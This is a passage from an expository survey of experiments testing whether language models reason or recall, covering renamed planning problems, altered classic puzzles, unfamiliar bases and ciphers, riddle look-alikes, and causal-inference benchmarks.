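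The models' fall to near zero was much more severe than the effect on people, who were slow but eventually solved the puzzle. But people could take half an hour, while ordinary models wrote little or nothing before answering. Prompting them to reason step by step did not change the overall result. The partial recovery of o1, which had learned to write long chains of thought, suggests that some of the failures came from a lack of working space. The section on evidence from inside the network describes what happens within a model while it works on Mystery Blocksworld.

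Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names more precisely by replacing them gradually. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight, non-reasoning model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. The problems were small, with at most eight blocks, and could be solved in ten moves or fewer.

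| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

Qwen solved 27 of the 40 problems with ordinary names and 16 without them. The sample is too small for the differences between neighbouring rows to mean much, and even the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly. But the structure of the problems stayed the same, so its difficulty can't explain the fall.

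Debnath and colleagues also show that structure alone can predict how long a solution will be. They used a standard estimate from classical planning, calculated as if an action never made a true fact false. Picking up a block, for instance, would leave it on the table as well as in the hand. In three sets of problems, the estimates almost correctly ranked problems by the length of their shortest solution, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). The estimate does not depend on names, so it can't predict that Qwen will solve a problem in plain words and fail when the names change.

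Qwen never refused to answer. Its extra failures came from malformed actions and actions whose requirements were not met. A malformed action may be only a slip in copying an unfamiliar string, while an action with unmet requirements suggests that the model misapplied a rule or lost track of the blocks. People also made illegal moves in the monster puzzles before they had learned the rules. Qwen's instructions were to work through the changes but write only the final plan, which is rather like asking someone to solve Monster Change in their head. The experiment shows that names affect this model's performance, but not whether they help it retrieve a plan or follow the rules.

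### What newer models do

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much larger problems and later added models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains (kinds of planning problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

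Each prompt contained the formal description of the domain and the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. A validation program checked every plan, and valid plans of any length counted. In the obfuscated version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name, including object names, with a random string.

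They ran three classical planners on the same problems, with up to 30 minutes for each. Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's 2023 tracks, solved the most of the three, 234. With plain names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, GPT-5 solved 205 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157. With random strings, Gemini's score fell 6% to 231, GPT-5's fell 26% to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's fell 41% to 93.

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 20 of the plain problems and none of the obfuscated ones, much like the models that Valmeekam and colleagues had tested. So an easier form of obfuscation does not explain the newer results. GPT-5 also found a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator carrying passengers to their floors. That is far longer than the 255-move Tower of Hanoi solutions that reasoning models were failing to produce in early 2025, although elevator plans are easier in one respect, because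 they repeat the same few actions.

Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated problems. As in the human results, the unfamiliar description mostly added work. Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of its 14 lost problems.

The results are strong evidence against two simple explanations of Gemini's success. Gemini can't have been recalling stored answers, because the problems were new and very large. If it had been relying on similar wording, random strings should have reduced its performance by far more than 6%. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval remains possible for this model only if "approximate" includes structural similarity.

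### Recognising a puzzle from its structure

Corrêa and colleagues searched the reasoning text that Gemini returns for signs that it had recognised the obfuscated domains. Gemini consistently identified four of them and never identified the other four. One that it identified was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, although every name was a random string.

The table shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain the models solved, first with plain names and then with random strings. The subtotals are sums of the published results.

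| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 | 21 |
| Sokoban | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 | 22 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 | 33 |
| **Recognised by Gemini** | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 | 105 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 | 23 |
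| Miconic (an elevator) | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 | 45 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 | 31 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 | 30 |
| **Not recognised by Gemini** | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 | 129 |

Gemini lost only seven problems in the domains it did not recognise, the same number as in the domains it did. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability can't be reduced to recalling known domains. The figures support this conclusion, because if recognition mainly explained Gemini's success with random strings, it should have lost more problems in the domains it did not recognise.

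But the other two models lost a larger share of their solved problems in the four domains that Gemini recognised than in the rest. GPT-5 lost 41% in those four and 17% in the rest, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Random strings seem to hurt performance more in those four domains, so we might have expected Gemini to lose more there too. Recognising the domains may have protected it, or it may be better at working with unfamiliar rules, but the totals don't show which.

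The evidence that Gemini failed to recognise the other four domains is also weaker than it looks. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, note that Gemini's public interface provides only a summary of its reasoning, so Gemini may have recognised a domain without the summary mentioning it. It may also have used a familiar procedure without identifying its source, as most of Gunzelmann and Blessing's participants did. All eight domains were public before these models were trained.

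With one attempt per problem, differences of a few problems could also be due to chance. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random strings than with plain names, though the random strings are unlikely to have made the problems easier.

Even where Gemini clearly recognised the domain, it still had to work out the plan. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up, a well-known strategy that always gives a valid plan, though often a longer one than necessary. To apply this strategy, it had to work out from a jumbled list of facts which block was on which, and then keep track of perhaps hundreds of blocks. Gemini was therefore executing a known algorithm, which doesn't show that it could have devised one.

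### Turning blocks into a graph

Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by describing it as a puzzle about a graph, a set of points joined by links. The table became a "root", and each tower became a chain of "nodes" leading away from it. Where the ordinary version has

> unstack b1 from b4
> put down b1

the graph version has

> DETACH_NODE(n1, n4)
> ATTACH_TO_ROOT(n1)

Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems with up to 220 goal blocks. Gemini had to uncover each goal block in a different tower and add it to a new one. In the ordinary version, it could solve problems with more than 100 goal blocks. In the graph version, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 and failed consistently beyond 150. When the towers also grew taller, Gemini started making mistakes on smaller problems in the graph version than in the ordinary one, but it also solved some larger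 problems. Bohnet and colleagues argue that the model must be reasoning about the structure, because the graph version contains no hint of blocks or gravity.

This is good evidence that Gemini did not need the vocabulary of Blocksworld, but the new vocabulary is also meaningful. The prompt explains in English that only a "leaf", a node with nothing attached below it, can be detached. Programmers use the same words for tree structures, which are common in training text. The graph version is therefore closer to replacing missionaries with elves than to replacing names with random strings, and a model could solve it using what it knows about trees.

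Bohnet and colleagues emphasize finding the shortest possible plans, and they say in the abstract that the models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". But they also report that Gemini solved about 58% of the standard goal-block problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

A shortest plan is also less impressive on these problems than it sounds. Each goal block is in a different tower, and the one that belongs at the bottom of the new tower is already on the table. The player has to remove every block that covers a goal block, which takes two actions per block, and then spend two actions on each goal block that goes onto the new tower. With *k* goal blocks and *d* covering blocks in total, the minimum is

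2*d* + 2(*k* − 1).

The obvious method of clearing the goal blocks and then stacking them in order takes exactly this many actions. A model can therefore find a shortest plan without comparing alternatives.

When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the obvious method no longer guaranteed a shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. This change tells us more about Gemini's method than renaming does, because it affects how well a familiar strategy works. Renaming doesn't change the solutions, so a model that recognises the structure can keep using the method it knows. It loses that advantage when a puzzle keeps the familiar words but changes the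 rules.

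## Familiar puzzles with changed rules

The converse of renaming a puzzle is to keep the familiar wording but change a rule, so that the remembered answer is wrong. A model that works from the rules should find the new answer, while one that retrieves should give the old one. Mistakes are more informative here than in most tests, because a wrong answer that exactly matches the original puzzle's answer was probably retrieved.

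### Two altered Towers of Hanoi

Suppose we drop the Tower of Hanoi rule that a disk can't go on a smaller one. The player still moves one disk at a time from the top of a peg, and the tower must end up on peg C in its original order. Ten disks now take 19 moves instead of 1,023.

The player first moves the nine smaller disks to peg B one by one, which turns that part of the tower upside down. Disk 10 then goes to C, and the nine disks follow it one by one, which turns them the right way up again. With *n* disks, this takes

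(*n* − 1) + 1 + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1 moves.

No solution is shorter. Every smaller disk has to leave A before the largest can move. When the largest disk makes its last move to C, that peg must be empty, because the largest disk has to end up at the bottom. Every smaller disk is then on another peg and has to move again. So each smaller disk moves at least twice and the largest at least once.

The question has to ask for the fewest moves, because the old 1,023-move solution is still legal and a simulator that accepts any valid list would mark it correct. The test also needs more than two disks, since two disks take three moves with or without the size rule. Finally, the question should say that the tower must keep its order. Otherwise, ten moves are enough for ten disks, because the player can move each disk straight to C and leave the tower upside down, and a model that answers "10" may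 have understood the rules.

A second variant keeps the size rule but adds a fourth peg, D. Four disks then need 9 moves instead of 15:

> disk 1 to B, disk 2 to D, disk 1 to D, disk 3 to B,
> disk 4 to C,
> disk 3 to C, disk 1 to B, disk 2 to C, disk 1 to C.

Nine moves is the minimum. Just before disk 4 first moves, it is alone on its peg and the peg it is moving to is empty, so the three smaller disks are on the other two pegs and at least two of them share one. The smaller of those two had to leave A before the larger could, then move again to get on top of it. That makes at least four moves before disk 4 moves, and the same argument in reverse gives at least four afterwards.

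The four-peg puzzle is well known too, so a model could retrieve the answer 9. The version without the size rule is probably a better test. It is also easier than the original, so a model that answers 1,023 probably isn't failing because the puzzle is too hard.

### Adding in base 9

The best-known early tests of this kind come from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 11 tasks under their usual assumptions and under altered ones. The altered tasks included adding two-digit numbers in base 9, running programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judging whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

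In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and you carry when a column reaches nine. To add 35 and 27, you add 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, and a model that answers 62 has added in base 10.

A model might also fail because it does not understand what "base 9" means. Wu and colleagues checked for this by asking a much simpler question about the changed rules. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain its errors on most tasks.

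GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did consistently worse on the altered tasks, though they usually did better than chance. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

An altered task may be harder as well as less familiar. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit, and that someone who recalls a tune in its usual key must then transpose it. Their choice of bases provides a partial control. Bases 8 and 16 are further from base 10 than bases 9 and 11 are, but they are common in computing, and every model did better in them. We would expect this result if familiarity mattered, and it is hard to explain by difficulty.

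This doesn't mean that the models had memorised the sums. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a procedure learned mainly from base-10 examples would produce the same pattern. They also conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, partly because models that did better on the ordinary tasks generally did better on the altered ones too.

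None of the four models was a reasoning model. Wu and colleagues did not test people, although they expected people to adapt to the altered conditions if they had enough time.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Iman Mirzadeh (who later co-wrote the Apple study) and colleagues, made smaller changes to school maths questions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results, reporting that common models became less accurate when the numbers were changed and when irrelevant information was added. For example, a question about the price of six pencils might mention that two of them are blue. A model that subtracts two is following a pattern of using every number in the question.

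Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method, so a model that has learned the method should still solve it, unless the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant clause also makes the question longer, which can itself lower accuracy. A fair control would add a clause of the same length that contains no number the model could misuse.

In 2025, Malek and colleagues found that irrelevant text could still make language models overlook essential statements in word problems. They generated problems about people who exchange and eat apples, then mixed in sentences about other people. The models they tested included reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. This looks more like failing to find the relevant facts than repeating the answer to a familiar puzzle.

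### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same decoding procedure works for all 25 possible shifts, but a few are much more common on the internet than the rest. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, and under 3% with any other shift.

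Familiarity explains why shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were exceptions. A shift of 13 is also easier because 13 is half of 26, so shifting forwards and backwards gives the same result and a decoder can't go wrong by moving in the wrong direction. But this isn't true of 1 and 3, where GPT-4 also did fairly well. Small shifts are easier to count, but that doesn't explain why 2 was so much harder than 3.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same researchers (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) later tested a preview of OpenAI's o1 on common and rare versions of five tasks, such as making an acronym from the first letters of a list of words (common) or the second letters (rare). Earlier models had done much worse on at least some of the rare versions. On the original test sets, o1 did about equally well on both versions.

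The tasks might have been too easy to reveal a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the hidden messages were less predictable, it decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens on rare acronyms, even though it got 99.9% of them right. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the previous section solved nearly as many planning problems when the names were random strings, but it had to work harder.

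In the shift cipher test, o1's accuracy also depended on the hidden message, falling from 92% when it was very probable text to 47% when it was very improbable. Shifting letters along the alphabet takes the same work whatever they spell, so a program would be equally accurate on both.

This suggests that o1 combined the procedure with guesses about what the message was likely to say. The guesses would sometimes be useful, since anyone decoding by hand can correct a slip when a word comes out as nonsense. But a method that depends on them is least reliable when the answer is surprising. In terms of the five possibilities, o1 seems to have been executing a known algorithm with help from heuristics.

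### Made-up alphabets

Letter-string analogies ask someone to work out a change and apply it elsewhere. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". After a 2023 study claimed that GPT-3 could reason by analogy, critics tested whether it could also do so with an invented alphabet. One of these tests, *Response* (2023), used an alphabet that begins

> x y l k w b f z t n j r.

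Suppose the alphabet is reordered so that "w" follows "k" and "j" follows "n". If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", the last letter has moved one place along, so "f z t n" should become "f z t j". A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet would answer "f z t o".

*Response* also gave the problems to people to check that the problems were sound, since a model's failure tells us little if the question is unclear to everyone. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that language models did worse with altered alphabets than with the ordinary one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they rearranged between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols, and compared GPT models with people. They also asked the models which letter came next in each alphabet, and most of the answers were right.

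However, knowing the next letter may not be enough. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) replies that some of the altered problems used a larger step between letters and so required counting, which language models were bad at. A model could understand the analogy and still miscount positions in an unfamiliar list. As evidence, the paper notes that a model able to run code often used it to find exact positions in a list.

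Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for the letter two or more places along in the alphabet, without any analogy. If a model gets those questions right and the analogies wrong, counting is not the cause. Running code would not separate the explanations, because it removes the difficulty of counting without showing how much of the failure that difficulty caused. The GPT models in these studies were not reasoning models, which can write out the alphabet and count along it.

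### New automata, or harder ones?

The same difficulty affects a test of newer models. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time. After each letter, the machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and it accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

The study used 90 problems with solutions on public websites or in textbooks, and 180 new ones. The researchers wrote 60 of the new problems by hand. For the other 120, they generated random machines, used algebra to work out a formula for the strings that each machine accepts, and gave the model only the formula.

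| Model | Public problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 89.5% | 59.1% |

All three models also correctly answered 50 out of 50 textbook questions about automata. Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on the public problems mainly reflects memorisation. They illustrate this with two problems that they say need similar reasoning. All three models solved the public one, in which the machine must accept strings of *a*s and *b*s whose third-to-last letter is *a*. They all failed the new one, in which the fourth-to-last letter must be *a* and no *a* may come anywhere after "bb".

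But the second problem is much harder. For the first, the machine only has to remember the last three letters, which takes 2³ = 8 states. The smallest complete machine for the second has 17 states. On the study's scale, a problem is hard if its machine has 13 or more states, and 74 of the 180 new problems are hard. The models therefore faced larger problems as well as newer ones.

Shelat and colleagues also gave models hints after a failure, and the results suggest that difficulty mattered. On easy problems, showing a model some strings that its automaton had misclassified fixed 57% to 85% of the failures. On hard problems, 39% to 54% of the failures remained after three hints, the last of which described the exact error. Gemini's success rate on the new problems rose from 29.3% to 54.0% when the prompt described four standard ways to build an automaton. Some of its failures therefore came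 from not using methods it could carry out, although trying four methods may also have given it more chances to succeed.

The published script for the experiments limits replies to 4,000 tokens, which leaves little room for working out a large machine. A better comparison would raise that limit and match each public problem with a new one whose smallest machine has the same number of states. It would still test new cases rather than changed rules, because the textbook methods work on all 180 new problems.

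### Making the puzzle easier

If the change makes a puzzle easier, greater difficulty can't explain a model's failure. Malek and colleagues used this idea in a set of 97 "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles that they edited slightly to make the answer obvious. One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

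The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to share one colour, the other two colours must both be at zero, so their difference must be zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of three never bring any of these to zero.

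The unpuzzle, an easier version of the original puzzle, raises the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15 to match the number of yellow ones. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the unpuzzles, where they often reused steps from the solution to the harder puzzle.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in unfamiliar settings, keeping the same logic. The chameleons became football fans, with equal numbers supporting Spurs and Arsenal at the start. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, they switch to a third team. Every model, including reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, did better on these versions than on the unpuzzles that looked like the originals. The models could therefore handle the logic at least some of the time, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle made them worse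 at it. This is stronger evidence of retrieval than a fall in accuracy alone.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles to test whether newer models had overcome the problem. The models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the variants OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. Reasoning seems to have helped a great deal, though it may not account for the whole gain, since these are different models.

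Not all of these variants are easier than the originals. In one classic riddle, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. In a variant, the day is hot and rainy, and the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet". The intended answer is that the dog is bald, a new trick that plenty of people would miss. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to limit the possible answers, for example by asking whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald.

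### Suspecting a misprint

A model might also give the old answer because it treats the change as a mistake in the question. Someone who has seen the chameleon puzzle many times could reasonably take 15 purple chameleons for a typo. Chatbot users often make such errors and usually want an answer to the question they meant to ask.

This explanation is less convincing when the change could hardly be accidental. In the original Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, pairs of rabbits breed every month and the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A non-reasoning model answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and used the Fibonacci numbers.

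In this example, the model identified the changed rule but then generated reasons to disregard it, which is a different error from misreading the rule. A longer chain of thought can make this error worse by allowing more room to justify the familiar answer. The example does not show how often this happens.

The simplest control is to tell the model that the wording is deliberate and that it should answer the question exactly as written. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried something similar with five small open models, telling them not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best model still got only 56.4% of the variants right. Charitable reading may therefore explain some of the errors, though larger models could respond differently to such a prompt. It would also help to ask the model to restate the rules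 before it answers, because a model that restates the changed rule correctly and then gives the old answer has not simply overlooked the change.

### Riddles without a trick

People also misread questions that look familiar, so we need to compare models with people before treating these errors as peculiar to language models. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with 30 riddles and 30 look-alikes. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solver must explain how. The usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the look-alike, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday.

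Nine models answered each question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each. On average, the models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the look-alikes. People got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes right. Of the models' wrong answers to look-alikes, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The table shows, for some of the models, how many riddles each could reproduce almost exactly and how many questions it got right.

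| | Riddles reproduced | Riddles correct | Look-alikes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike. We would expect this if the models were recalling answers. But some of the effect may come from the questions themselves. Several of the most famous riddles end with "What am I?", and their look-alikes can be vague. One describes something that feels the wind and has a mouth, ears and a body, and the expected answer is "a person".

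The comparison with people is less fair than it appears. Each person answered three riddles and three look-alikes in one session, so they could notice that some of the questions were straightforward. The models saw each question separately, and "How is this possible?" suggests there is something to explain. Comparing the models' answers with only each person's first answer would remove this difference.

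People also rarely knew the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few answers from participants who had seen the riddle before, and the low score on genuine riddles suggests that most of the others had no answer to recall. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond to altered versions of riddles they know well.

Older research suggests that people can make similar mistakes. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people practised measuring out water with three jars, using a long method that worked every time. Many then kept using it even when a shorter one would work. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, for example, they measured 20 units by filling the largest jar and pouring off 23, 3 and 3, although they could have filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3. To test people more fairly on the riddles, researchers would need to teach them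 the originals first and give them the look-alikes later.

Fascendini and colleagues also asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and report that no model used its thinking mode. The results therefore describe quick answers. A reasoning model with time to check the question might do better, just as o3 did better than GPT-4o on the altered puzzles.

Even so, the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised equal shares of the riddles, but Gemini solved 86.0% of the look-alikes and Claude 34.6%. According to the study's statistical estimates, Gemini looked for a trick in about 3% of the look-alikes and Claude in 78%. A language model that remembers the original riddle therefore doesn't necessarily repeat its answer. The scores don't show whether Gemini worked out what each question required or had learned from similar altered riddles, which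 had been circulating online for at least two years by then.

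## Tests of causal understanding

A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi after a rule change should know something about what moves do, because the new rule changes their effects. Researchers have tried to test such causal knowledge directly. This is difficult mainly because text is full of causal statements, so a model that says moving disk 3 frees disk 4 may have worked this out or may have read it.

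### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, called association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose someone photographs the three-disk puzzle at the start and after each of the seven moves of the shortest solution.

Association concerns what you can infer about one thing from observing another. If a photograph shows disk 2 on peg C, you can infer that disk 3 is there too, because disk 2 is on C only after moves 6 and 7, and disk 3 is on C both times. So P(disk 3 on C | disk 2 on C) = 1.

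Intervention is about what happens when someone acts. If the player starts by moving disk 1 to B and disk 2 to C, disk 3 is still on A, so P(disk 3 on C | do(disk 2 on C)) = 0. The "do" means that someone put disk 2 on C, rather than just observed it there. Anyone who relied on the photographs would give the opposite answer.

A counterfactual question asks how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. For example, a player has built the tower on peg B in seven moves, starting by moving disk 1 to B. Would the tower have ended up on C if that first move had gone to C? It would have if the player was following Olive's alternating rule without thinking about the goal, but a player aiming for B would probably have corrected the mistake. Answering the question therefore requires working out from the actual moves how the player was choosing them.

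*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) discusses a theorem about these levels, the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that observations cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. For example, no number of photographs of correct solutions can rule out a mechanism that drags disk 3 to C whenever someone puts disk 2 there.

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues point out that a language model, which learns by predicting text and never intervenes in the world, may get around the theorem's apparent limit because the text may already contain the causal assumptions. For example, a model can learn from Wikipedia that altitude affects temperature, which a researcher could infer from measurements in many towns.

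Their other example is a published correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. National wealth probably explains both, so eating more chocolate would not win more prizes. The consumption figures can't show this, but a model trained on an article that explains it can answer an intervention question by associating the question with a sentence in the article. Zečević and colleagues call such models causal parrots. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the model's training error.

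They concede that proving this would require tracing where the causal facts in the training data came from, which is hardly feasible. Instead, they tested how well models answered causal questions. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right. They suspect that GPT-4 was trained on these questions, because an earlier version of the paper was online.

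But GPT-4 also answered all six questions about chains of invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong". Since no article explains what a Quab causes, GPT-4 must have applied a general pattern to facts it had just been given, which is more than the strict version of the conjecture allows. It may still have learned the pattern from text, as a model can learn the recursive Hanoi method from a tutorial.

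Zečević and colleagues also suggest that learning a causal fact from measurements counts as understanding it, while reading the conclusion does not. By that standard, few people understand that mountains are cold because they are high, since most learned this from others rather than from measurements. A more useful test is whether the reader, human or machine, can apply the fact to a case the text did not cover.

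### Questions that common knowledge can't answer

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, removed familiar facts from the questions. Each question in their Corr2Cause set states which of up to six variables correlate, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. The variables are identified only by letters, and the questions assume there are no hidden variables.

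If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, then both must cause C, since any other arrangement of the two links would make A and B correlate. If A and B also correlate with each other, but A gives no further information about B once C is known, three arrangements fit: A causes C, which causes B; B causes C, which causes A; or C causes both. A causes C in only one of these, so we can't conclude that it does.

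None of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did well. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are right with the share of valid claims it finds. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. Training a smaller model on the questions raised its F1 to 94.7, but its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers paraphrased the claims and to 67.9 when they replaced A, B, C with Z, Y, X. Neither change affects whether a claim is valid, so the trained model had learned at least some of its answers from the wording.

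All five untrained models did better when they were given a method to follow. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led them through a standard algorithm one sub-question at a time. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links that the correlations rule out, and then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. The results held up when the researchers changed the names or the wording. The models were carrying out a method that the researchers had supplied, as with Olive's rule in the million-move experiment.

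CLadder, also from 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a program generates a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), computes the answer to a question about it, and uses templates to turn the graph and question into a short story with a yes-or-no question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that the story includes the graph and all the necessary numbers. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can carry out formal causal inference, not whether it can discover what causes what. Early models made systematic errors on the intervention and counterfactual questions.

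### Have newer models learned causal inference or CLadder?

Recent reasoning models answer more than 90% of CLadder questions correctly. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. A program generates the questions, so they contain regularities that a model can exploit. For example, many questions about the effect of a treatment give the chance of the outcome without the treatment and then with it, so a model can answer by comparing the two numbers and ignoring the graph.

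To test how well such shortcuts work, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, using only surface features such as a question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contained certain words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on their 9,866 newly generated questions and that of three language models, one of them tested with and without reasoning. It also shows two of the ten question types separately.

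| | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

An overall score of 87% clearly doesn't require causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues go further and conclude that the language models most likely learned the shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data. The models could plausibly have seen CLadder, since copies are all over the web and another group saw OpenAI's o4-mini produce CLadder-style text without being asked to.

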